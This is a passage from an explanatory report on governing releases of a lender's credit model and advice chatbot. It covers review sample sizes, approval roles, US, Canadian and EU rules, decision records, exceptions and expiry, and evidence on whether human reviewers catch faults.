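For a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 384. Because the chatbot produces only 12,000 answers a day, a standard correction reduces the number to 373. That margin is of little use if faults are rare, since an estimate of "5%, give or take 5 points" could mean almost no faults or one answer in ten. The table shows how much the number depends on the aim:

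| Aim | Answers to review |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing a fault, if 5% of answers are faulty | 59 |
| 95% chance of seeing a fault, if 0.1% are faulty | about 2,650 |
| Estimate the fault rate to within 5 points | 373 |
| Estimate a rate near 5% to within 1 point | about 1,600 |
| 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.2% to 7.1% between versions | about 500 from each version |

The last row uses the increase in invented content after the chatbot's document collection was rebuilt. A team reading 50 answers a day would need ten days to gather 500 from the new version.

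Rare faults are the hardest to find this way. If 0.1% of answers are faulty, the chatbot gives 12 faulty answers a day, and a daily sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including one. Over 30 days the chance rises to 78%, but by then customers have received 360 faulty answers. For advice that could cost someone their savings, the company would do better to read answers on the riskiest subjects, or those that customers complained about. This finds more faults, but the company cannot use it to estimate the overall rate, so it may need a random sample as well.

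These numbers also hold only if reviewers recognise every fault. If they notice only four out of five, meeting the first aim in the table takes 74 answers instead of 59.

The company also has to decide how to respond to a fault in the sample. Suppose it accepts a fault rate of 1% but withdraws the chatbot whenever a reviewer finds a faulty answer. If reviewers check 59 answers a day, it would withdraw an acceptable chatbot on about 45% of days. If it waits for a second fault, it will withdraw an acceptable chatbot much less often, but it will also react more slowly when the rate has risen to 5%. The formulas give the chance of each mistake, and someone at the company has to decide which is worse.

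## Who should make the decision, and how long should it hold?

The lender's product manager, compliance officer, lawyer and model risk validator all have views on whether version 15 should go live. If the lender has not settled which of them decides what, the decision can fall to whoever can edit the gate's rules. It can then stay in force for years because nobody is responsible for reviewing it.

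### Four roles at the gate

The lender needs someone to own the policy, someone to advise on the law, someone to test the model independently and someone to authorise the release. It could divide their powers like this:

| Role | May decide | May not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Policy owner | The fairness measure, the groups to compare and the threshold | Whether one version gets an exception |
| Lawyer | Which readings of the law are defensible, and how risky each one is | Which of several lawful options is fairest |
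| Independent validator | Whether the evidence about this version is sound | Whether to pass a version that failed a rule |
| Release authority | Whether to deploy this version, including by exception | What the rule will be for later versions |

Suppose version 16 has an impact ratio of 0.78 and the threshold is 0.80. The validator checks that the figure is right and that the test included enough applicants. The lawyer advises whether releasing the model would break the law. If it clearly would, nobody at the lender can approve the release. If the law is unsettled, the release authority can accept the risk and grant an exception. The policy owner may decide that 0.80 was a poor choice and change it for future versions, but should not change it to let version 16 pass.

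In a small company, one person may hold two of these roles. Some combinations do little harm, such as a lawyer who also owns the policy. It is much riskier to let the person who wants the release also judge the evidence for it.

### US banks: who can stop a model

For 15 years, US banks worked from SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued in 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The text in FDIC (2024) divides the work into ownership, controls and compliance. The model's owner, in the business unit, is accountable for the model's use and performance. Control staff manage the independent validation and should have the authority to restrict a model's use. Internal audit checks that both groups do their jobs, without repeating the validation.

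The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced this text in April 2026. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. It is less specific about almost everything else:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
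| Roles | Describes the duties of owners, control staff and auditors | Recommends clear roles and leaves the bank to define most of them |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and how it changes |
| Use before validation is complete | Control staff may allow it temporarily, subject to controls such as deadlines and limits on use | Acceptable in some circumstances, such as an urgent business need, with suitable controls |

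The new guidance also states that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. If the lender were a large US bank, the guidance would cover its credit model but not its advice chatbot. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of national banks, the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The notice also withdrew the regulator's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

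The guidance's definition of "model" excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. The lender's gate divides one approval rate by another and compares the result with 0.80, so it seems to fall outside the guidance, even though it decides whether the credit model goes live. If so, the lender would have to choose to have someone validate the gate as well.

"Model risk" means the potential for adverse financial consequences. If a model wrongly refuses 80 creditworthy people, the bank loses some interest and perhaps faces a lawsuit, while the people refused may lose a car or a job. A validator who follows the definition closely will look hard for losses to the bank, but needs a separate instruction to look for unfairness to applicants.

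### Canada: approval by level of impact

Canada's federal government links the seniority of the person who approves a system to the harm the system could do. Its rules cover software that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as whether someone is eligible for a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set these requirements in its 2023 version:

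| Impact level | Expert review | Decisions about individuals | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | None | Software may decide alone | No approval required |
| II (moderate) | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | No approval required |
| III (high) | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The deputy head, the department's most senior official |
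| IV (very high) | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The last two columns separate the release decision from decisions about individuals. At level III, an official must decide each person's case, and the deputy head must approve the system that advises that official.

The lack of a named approver at the lower levels was a weakness. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme approve systems at levels I and II. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive on June 24, 2025, partly to make senior staff more accountable. Departments must now approve their impact assessments as well as review and update them.

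The assessment is a questionnaire whose score determines who has authority. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. If a project earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score.

Suppose a project has a risk score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at level III. If it scores 60 points for safeguards, exactly 80% of the maximum, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to level II. With 59 points it stays at level III. Under the 2023 approval rules, the project would therefore need the deputy head's approval with 59 points but not with 60. The same deduction can move a project from level IV to level III, which transfers the decision from ministers to an official.

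The deduction is defensible because it rewards departments for good safeguards, and a well-guarded system is less likely to cause harm. But the approver's seniority should arguably depend on how much harm the system would do if the safeguards failed.

Departments using the tool must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. On the risk questions, this lowers the impact level, so a team that has not found out whether its decisions are reversible could end up with a less senior approver than a team that has. A fail-closed gate would hold the release instead.

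The official responsible for the programme also completes the assessment, so the people who want the system help determine who must approve it. Departments must repeat the assessment just before the system goes into use and publish the final version. Publication lets outsiders dispute the answers, an option the lender's customers don't have.

### Should whoever bears the consequences decide?

Many organisations use models that another company developed, so two companies make release decisions about the same model. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares two views of which company should make the final decision. One view gives special authority to the developers of the most capable models, because they know most about what a model can do and how it might fail. Wang's main example is Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy relies on capability thresholds, risk reports,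 approval by executives and, in some cases, external review.

Wang would instead give final authority over an action to the organisation that authorises it and answers for the result. A developer may understand its model well but know nothing about a customer's contracts, local law or internal approvals. Wang calls the danger of giving developers the final say "authority without consequence". He still wants developers to be able to hold back models with dangerous capabilities, so he gives each side a different decision. For the lender's chatbot, the developer would decide whether the underlying model is safe to offer at all, the lender would decide whether to let it advise people about loans, and both approvals would be needed.

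Wang works for a company and argues for a particular framework for recording and approving AI actions, so his comparison is not neutral. The larger difficulty is that his principle, taken literally, would give a say to the applicants as well as the lender. The lender bears the legal and commercial consequences of version 15, but applicants also bear the consequences of being refused.

In the earlier example, when the lender flagged fewer people in group A, it gave loans to 44 more creditworthy borrowers and 67 more people who would default. Four kinds of people could decide whether to accept this trade-off.

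Engineers can show which options exist and whether a better model would avoid the choice. But they are not trained to judge how many defaults are worth accepting to avoid one wrongful refusal. If they choose anyway, the choice may appear only as a setting in the code, where nobody else will notice it.

Managers can weigh the options against the company's aims and be held responsible for the result, but they would know more about bad loans than about mistaken refusals. The lender's accounts would show the 67 defaults but not the 44 good borrowers it refused, because the lender never learns that they would have repaid.

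Affected people can correct this, but they disagree. A creditworthy person in group A gains from the change, while someone who borrows and then defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused. A panel of current customers would leave out everyone the lender turned away, so the lender would need to recruit some refused applicants, explain the numbers in plain terms and ask for their views before it decides.

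Consultation can also count for very little. In the Canadian questionnaire, it accounts for 10 of the 75 points for safeguards, so a project that scored nothing for consultation could still earn the other 65 (87%) and get the full deduction from its risk score.

When the state uses the system, elected officials have the best claim to decide, because people cannot apply for welfare elsewhere. But ministers cannot examine every quarterly update, and Canada's 2023 rules sent them only level IV systems. They can have more influence by setting the fairness policy and leaving their officials to apply it to each version. For a private lender, the legislature sets outer limits, such as the ban on using a different cut-off for women, and the company chooses within them.

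The best arrangement for the lender is probably for engineers to prepare the options, affected people to comment on them, and a named senior manager to choose and give reasons. This leaves the company with the final say, although the decision affects other people more. The main protection against a self-serving choice is a record that a regulator or court can later read.

### What the record should contain

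A pipeline's logs show that version 15 passed and who approved it, but usually not what other options the lender had. A reviewer who sees only the chosen option cannot tell whether the lender considered any others. The lender also needs to record who is worse off under the chosen option, because "acceptable fairness trade-off" could describe almost anything.

Here is a record for version 15, assuming that the lender makes car loans in the United States and that groups A and B are two regions:

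| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release version 15 with the same cut-off in both regions. The gate will require flags to be correct about equally often in each. |
| Option rejected | Flag fewer people in region A. Per 1,000 borrowers there, this would mean 44 more loans to creditworthy people and 67 more defaults. |
| Option rejected | Flag more people in region B so that the error rates match. This would wrongly refuse 50 more people there and help nobody in region A. |
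| Who bears the cost | Creditworthy applicants in region A. The model wrongly refuses 10% of them, against 4.4% in region B. |
| Legal reading | The revised Regulation B does not recognise claims based on effects alone, but two lawsuits challenge it. Region can stand in for race, so a lawyer has reviewed why the model uses it. State law needs a separate opinion. |
| Dissent | The head of customer complaints would have flagged fewer people in region A, because many refused applicants there have no other lender nearby. |
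| Reply to the dissent | The extra defaults would leave more borrowers in region A with debts they cannot repay. The lender will look for a more accurate model before the next review. |
| Owner | Chief risk officer, for the policy. Credit committee, for the release. |
| Expiry | June 30, 2027, or the date of a court ruling on Regulation B if that comes first. |

The dissent is more useful than a note that "one member disagreed" because it makes a claim the next reviewer can test. The objection becomes weaker if the lender later finds that most refused applicants in region A borrowed elsewhere on similar terms, and stronger if it finds that they went to payday lenders.

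A frank record lets the lender explain its reasons years later without relying on memory, even if the people who made the decision have left. The record also helps anyone who sues the lender, because it shows that the lender knew about the disparity. Lawyers may therefore want to review the wording, though the test results already show the disparity itself.

The pipeline can enforce parts of the record:

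```
HOLD promotion of a model
  IF the decision record has expired
  OR wrongful refusals in region A > 12%
  OR either region's default rate is missing
```

This works only if the lender measures and stores those figures for every version. The study of 85 open-source projects found that developers rarely do this for fairness measures. Nirujan and colleagues also found that existing tools rarely connect what happens in live use with the people accountable for it. Without current data, a decision record will still expire on schedule, but it will not show that the decision has already gone wrong.

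### Exceptions that become policy

An exception lets one version through without changing the rule. The 2011 bank guidance allowed for control staff sometimes needing to grant exceptions. It said each bank's list of models should include any exceptions to policy, the people responsible and the period for which each model is expected to remain valid. The lender might let version 16 run for one quarter, only on small loans, while engineers look for the cause of the low ratio.

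Exceptions are harder to control when they repeat. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the lender grants exceptions to four versions in a row, with ratios of 0.78, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.77. The lender has then changed its policy without the policy owner's agreement. Anyone who reads the gate's code will still believe that the lender requires 0.80, but the developers will have learned that 0.77 is enough, and refusing the next version at 0.77 would look arbitrary.

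The FDIC text offers a useful comparison. When bank staff often override a model's output, it treats the overrides as a sign that the model may need revision. Frequent exceptions could likewise mean that a rule needs revision, but there are at least three explanations:

- The threshold is too strict, and the policy owner should lower it openly.
- The release authority is too lenient, and should start refusing.
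- The test is too small, and versions are failing by chance.

A model can fail a fairness check because of sampling error alone. Suppose a lender tests each version on 1,000 applicants from each group and approves 60% of the better-treated group. A model with a true impact ratio of 0.82 would score below the 0.80 threshold in more than a quarter of tests. The right response to those failures is to test on more applicants, since lowering the threshold would also let through models with a larger real disparity.

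A bank can often find out later whether an override was right. The lender cannot do that with a fairness exception, but it can count exceptions. A simple rule would allow one exception to each check in any 12 months. A second request would go to the policy owner, who would have to change the check or enforce it.

Changing the rule should also require more authority than granting an exception, because an exception at 0.77 expires after one version, while a threshold of 0.77 applies to every later version.

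### When to reopen a decision

An expiry date limits how many people a mistaken decision can affect. If the lender receives 5,000 applications a month, a decision that lasts six months covers about 30,000 of them, and one that lasts two years covers about 120,000. But the period can also be too short, because a committee that has to renew the same decision every month will probably stop reading the papers.

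The Government of Canada lets each department set its own schedule for reviewing an impact assessment. It suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in fast-changing conditions or have an impact level of III or IV. By that standard, a credit model should be reviewed more often than a tool that sorts internal mail.

The lender also has to decide what happens on the expiry date. If the pipeline only sends a reminder, the decision can continue indefinitely if nobody responds. If the pipeline switches off the live model, applicants may wait weeks for a loan. A sensible middle course is to keep the current version running but hold back new ones until someone renews or replaces the decision. The lender would also need to set a later date for withdrawing the current version if nobody has acted by then.

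Some events, such as a change to the system or its use, should reopen a decision early. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a new impact assessment after a significant modification, and says departments may also need to update their legal advice. For the lender, a new group of customers or a court ruling on Regulation B would be enough to reopen the decision.

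A change in the population is harder to notice, because the gate may keep passing the model. The lender's record requires flags to be correct equally often in both regions. Suppose the factory closure from the earlier example raises region A's default rate from 20% to 25%, while the model still catches 60% of defaulters and 60% of its flags are still correct. The model still passes the check, but the share of creditworthy people in region A whom it wrongly refuses rises from 10% to 13.3%, three times the rate in region B. No one has accepted this gap, which is wider than the 10% against 4.4% that the credit committee accepted. The 12% limit in the rule above would hold the next version and send the question back to the committee.

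The lender should reopen a decision only when there is a new fact, such as a changed default rate or a set of complaints with a common cause. If it reopens the decision whenever someone who lost the argument asks, the most persistent manager will eventually win, perhaps by asking when the main opponent is away.

### Who controls the gate's rules

The team that wants to release version 15 should be able to propose changes to the gate's rules but not approve them. It knows the model best and will often be the first to notice a faulty check. But according to the FDIC text, people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and they concentrate on the parts of the model that affect their own measured performance or pay. A product team with a launch date will likewise notice a check that wrongly blocks its model much sooner than one that wrongly passes it.

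The lender could keep the rules in a separate code repository where only the policy owner can approve a change. The same restriction should cover the code that calculates the impact ratio and selects the test data. Otherwise, a team that cannot edit the threshold could still pass the gate by changing which applicants are counted.

A formally independent validator may still have little influence. *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, an opinion article in the trade publication Risk.net, argues that warnings from model risk staff rarely lead to urgent action unless regulators step in. It quotes a model risk executive who considers it inevitable that banks put revenue first. If that is right, the 2026 guidance may weaken validators further, since a bank that ignores it will not face criticism for that alone. The article is one writer's view, but the FDIC text suggests that it can be tested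 at any company by looking for cases in which validation changed a model or restricted its use. If the lender's validator has reviewed 30 versions and never changed one, either the models were very good or the validator has little power.

Separation can also make the rules too strict. A policy owner who is blamed for bad releases but never hears about delayed good ones has an incentive to keep raising the threshold. Product teams will then ask for more exceptions, and may start to treat the gate as something to get around. The policy owner should therefore see any harm caused by blocking a release, including to applicants whom a better model would have approved sooner.

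## Do human reviewers improve release decisions?

The lender's validator may approve a bad model even if they are independent and have the power to hold a release. Reviewers get tired, trust software too much or too little, and have their own preferences. Most research on this problem is about people who decide individual cases with a machine's help, and it suggests that adding a person does not reliably correct a faulty system.

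### What the law expects of a reviewer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). For credit assessment, the duty starts in December 2027. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to stop or override the system (IAPP, *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*).

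It is hard to show that a reviewer is "aware" of a bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of a clear standard for "effective" oversight as an open problem and says compliance tests are likely to be complex.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. A lender can't avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, because regulators' guidance requires more than a "token gesture" (quoted by Ben Green, an algorithmic fairness researcher at the University of Michigan, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2021). Under the guidance,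 the reviewer also needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates credit scores and sells them to banks. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If the score had counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, applicants would have had no effective way to find out how the agency reached it.

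Human involvement is meaningful only if it could realistically change the result. A loan officer's review probably wouldn't be meaningful if the officer had two minutes, saw only the score and needed a manager's permission to depart from it.

These rules mostly protect people affected by individual decisions. Neither requires a person to approve version 15 before release. The validator's approval also wouldn't count as human involvement in the thousands of loan decisions that follow, because the validator never sees those applicants. The lender may need human review of both releases and individual decisions, and evidence that one kind of review works doesn't show that the other does.

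### Green's objection

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can recognise an algorithm's errors and will correct them. Green argues that the evidence suggests people are mostly unable to provide this oversight.

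He worries most that a promise of human oversight makes a doubtful algorithm easier to adopt. An agency that would struggle to defend its software can reply that an official makes the final decision. If the software then harms someone, the official who missed the error takes the blame, while the managers who bought it and the company that built it avoid responsibility.

This false sense of security can lead to more faulty releases. Suppose that 5 of every 100 releases that pass a company's automated tests are faulty, and that a reviewer catches 40% of the faulty ones. Three faulty releases go live instead of five, so even a weak reviewer helps. But if the company relies on the reviewer and drops an expensive test, 10 faulty releases in every 100 might reach review. The reviewer still catches 40%, so six go live, one more than if the company had kept the test and had no reviewer.

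Green's argument is therefore strongest against using reviewers to justify accepting weaker systems. It is weaker against adding a reviewer and changing nothing else, although the money spent on that reviewer could pay for better tests.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether human overseers prevent discrimination, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, then decided how much of a loan's proceeds to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well.

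The "generic" models used each applicant's gender and nationality, along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy in the lending task from 91.7% to 84.5%.

The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some participants had no AI, some had the fair model and some had the generic one. They earned more if the applicant they chose did well. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

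| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Gender bias in their choices | For women | None | For men |
| Nationality bias in their choices | For Germans | For Germans | For Germans |

The warning made no difference, as participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Even when the model clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, more than automation bias.

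Advice that people mostly ignored could still reverse the direction of their gender bias, because a small influence adds up if it always points the same way. Suppose people choose the woman in 52% of mixed pairs without AI and in 48% with it. Over 100,000 decisions, that difference moves 4,000 jobs or loans from women to men. Nobody would notice it in 12 decisions, so an auditor would have to look at the totals to find it.

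The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design team, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this conclusion for this kind of decision, though it used an artificial task with modest payments.

It also does not show that automation bias is rare. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post that summarises work by the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, describes a paradox in which accurate systems inspire trust, and that trust makes people less likely to notice when the systems fail. For example, a reviewer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

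A company can reduce over-reliance by making it harder for reviewers to accept the machine's advice without checking it. The same measure would make things worse for reviewers who already reject good advice, so the company first has to find out which mistake its reviewers make.

### From choosing applicants to reviewing releases

Many participants in the experiment preferred applicants of their own nationality. This preference has less opportunity to influence a validator, who reviews figures for whole groups, but it could still affect which gaps between groups the validator considers serious.

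Other findings seem more likely to apply to release reviews. The 13 participants interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. A release review involves that conflict more directly, since holding version 15 costs the lender money and annoys the validator's colleagues. The interviewees also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Validators get even less feedback, because they make few decisions and a lender may wait years for repayment data.

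Release reviewers do have some advantages. They can take days over one decision, ask for another test and consult a lawyer. They can also see a pattern across thousands of applicants that a loan officer would miss.

There is little direct evidence on how well human reviewers use these advantages. Few of the studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed evaluated how people and AI work together in real operations. At Meta, experts apparently concluded that human reviewers would have caught none of the incidents that followed automated approval. That finding favours the software, but it also suggests that human review would have added nothing in those cases.

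A company could test its own reviewers by inserting known faults into some old releases and letting half the reviewers see the gate's verdict while the others saw only the measurements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 60% of the faults and catching 75%, it would need about 150 reviews of faulty releases in each group. A large company could manage that, but the lender, with four releases a year, would have to run the test jointly with others.

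### Alert fatigue

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven group discussions with 37 people who build or monitor models at banks and other companies. Failures in these systems rarely cause a crash. One team discovered after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. Teams respond by adding more checks, but participants in two sessions said this produced many false alarms. Working out whether an alert matters often means asking a business analyst whether a sales campaign or a holiday explains it.

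People who receive too many useless alerts stop taking them seriously, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, lists it among the burdens of monitoring. Nirujan and colleagues, citing later work by Leest's group, report that some teams eventually ignore their monitoring or switch it off.

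Suppose a large company checks 185 releases a day, of which 5 are faulty. The check flags 80% of the faulty releases and 20% of the sound ones, so reviewers receive 40 a day, 4 faulty and 36 sound. A reviewer who approved all 40 without reading them would be right 90% of the time.

One of the teams in the discussions reduces false alarms by reacting only when several signals change together. The company could similarly add a second check that is equally accurate but makes its mistakes independently, and send a release to a person only when both checks flag it. Reviewers would then get about 10 releases a day, about 3 of them faulty, but the gate would let through an average of 1.8 faulty releases a day without human review, instead of 1. Whether the second check is worth adding depends on how much better people judge 10 releases than 40.

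### Forty cases and fourteen hours

A proper review of one release might take 30 minutes, so forty releases would take 20 hours. Two reviewers working seven hours each have 14 hours, or 21 minutes per release. If each loses an hour a day to meetings or other work, they have 18 minutes per release.

If the reviewers spend 30 minutes on each case, they finish 28 a day and leave 12, so 60 releases are waiting by the end of the first week. Product teams will then press for faster decisions. If the reviewers keep up instead, they have to skip part of the work, probably whatever nobody checks, such as reading the results for small groups. Green describes the same pressure in public agencies, where overseers are often "on a tight schedule" (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

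A third reviewer would raise the total to 21 hours, which is barely enough because 43 cases in a day would exceed it. Sending fewer cases may work better. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the faults they see when they have 21 minutes per case, and 90% when they have all the time they need. With 40 cases, they catch 2.4 of the 4 faulty releases. With the stricter pair of checks, they see 3.2 faulty releases on average but catch 2.9 of them, in about five hours of work. These detection rates are invented, but a company could measure its own before deciding how many cases to send.

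Protected time means that the company first sets how many minutes reviewers get for each case, then works out how many cases it can send them. Any cases beyond that number should wait. If the gate automatically releases models that nobody reviewed in time, a model can be approved just because there were too few reviewers.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers can disagree because one of them made a mistake, or because technical and business staff judge a model by different standards, as Leest and colleagues also found. If a model predicts an outcome for 10% of customers and 10% actually have it, a data scientist may call the model correct, while a business manager may call it wrong because it triggers more interventions than the company wants. Averaging their scores would hide the reason for the disagreement, as it would for the lawyers who scored the same credit system 1, 5 and 5.

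A simple agreement rate can make reviewers look more consistent than they are. If two reviewers each approve 95% of releases at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If the two reviewers agree on 92% of releases, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16, which is barely better than chance. They agree on the easy approvals but rarely on which releases to stop.

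### Why a low override rate proves little

Companies often count how many of the machine's recommendations their reviewers override. Suppose the gate recommends approval for 1,000 releases and the reviewers reject 20 of them, a rate of 2%. At least two very different situations fit that figure:

| | Careful reviewers | Inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty releases among the 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
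| Faulty releases rejected | 20 | 10 |
| Sound releases rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty releases that go live | 0 | 90 |

In the left-hand column, the automated checks are good and the reviewers find every remaining fault. In the right-hand column, the checks are poor and the reviewers miss nine faults in ten. A high override rate is just as ambiguous as a low one, because participants in the European experiment constantly departed from the AI's advice and earned less as a result.

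A target for overrides would make matters worse, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound releases. The override rate can still be a reason to look more closely at the reviews. If 10% of versions were faulty and a validator caught every one, the chance of no rejections in 30 versions would be about 4%.

Planted test cases can show whether reviewers are missing faults or have few to find. The company mixes releases with known faults in with the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. A planted fault might be a report that takes one group's error rate from the wrong version. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray scans. The careful reviewers in the table would catch nearly all of the planted faults, and the inattentive ones about a tenth.

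The company must also include sound releases, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted fault. It needs enough cases too, since if a reviewer catches 17 of 20 planted faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The pipeline must block planted releases whatever the reviewer decides, or the test could put a faulty model into use. The method works best for faults with a clear answer. It cannot show whether a reviewer is right to accept more defaults in exchange for fewer wrongful refusals, because nobody can specify the correct decision in advance.

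### Other ways to improve a review

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to ask reviewers for a verdict before they see the machine's. The validator needs some machine output to judge a model, since the error rates also come from software, but the gate can show these measurements and hide its own "pass" until the validator has recorded a provisional view. This gives the reviewer's own judgement more weight, which helps only if that judgement is good. In the European experiment, participants' own choices were biased and less profitable than the AI's. The best order may also vary with the task. For example, recruiters who look through an AI system's suggestions before searching for candidates themselves can produce lists that are fairer by gender than the system's.

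Written reasons make it harder to approve a release without reading the file, and they give a later auditor something to check. Many organisations ask for reasons only when a reviewer departs from the recommendation, which makes agreement the easier choice. The lender should require the same amount of writing whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees. Reviewers can still paste in a standard paragraph or have a language model draft one. Asking them which result would have changed their decision, had it been different, is more demanding, because an answer that names the wrongful refusal rate in region A is hard to reuse for another model.

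In a blind second review, another person judges the release without knowing the first reviewer's decision. *Article 14* of the AI Act already requires something similar for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

If either of two reviewers can hold a release and each catches 70% of faults, together they catch 91%. But if each also wrongly holds 10% of sound releases, together they hold 19%. Both figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, which they aren't when both reviewers rely on the same misleading test report. Reviewing all 40 cases twice would take 40 hours a day, so the company would probably give only a random sample a second review. Doing this for four cases a day would add two hours and let the company measure how consistent the reviewers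 are.

None of this matters if the reviewer cannot stop a release. The company can check whether reviewers have that power by looking at past holds, including how often a manager reversed them and whether the release had already gone live. But formal power may not be enough. The professionals interviewed followed what they thought their employer wanted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. If a validator's instructions list a large gap in wrongful refusals as a reason to hold a release, the validator can hold it as part of the job, without appearing disloyal.

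### Keeping a flawed reviewer for the sake of accountability

People may want a human reviewer even if that reviewer makes as many mistakes as the software. Someone harmed by a decision may want a person who can explain it, listen to an objection and answer for the result. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, links human oversight to a broad idea of fairness that includes accountability and empathy as well as freedom from discrimination.

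This argument is a good reply to anyone who would judge reviewers by their error rates alone, but Green fears organisations will misuse it. A validator who signs 20 releases a day, at 21 minutes each, is formally accountable for them but cannot examine them properly. If a release causes harm, the company can name the validator who approved it, even though the people who chose the staffing level contributed more to the mistake.

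The reply holds only if the reviewer had enough time and information to reach a different decision, and the power to enforce it. The reviewer must also be able to explain the decision to the people it affects or their representatives. Responsibility must also extend to whoever sets the workload. The lender could require the senior manager in charge of the process to sign a statement of how many cases each reviewer handled, how long they had and what share of planted faults they found.

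Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case. A private lender has no equivalent of public approval, but it can require the same evidence of itself. If its reviewers find only a tenth of the planted faults, the lender should not count their approval as a safeguard when it decides how thoroughly to test version 16.
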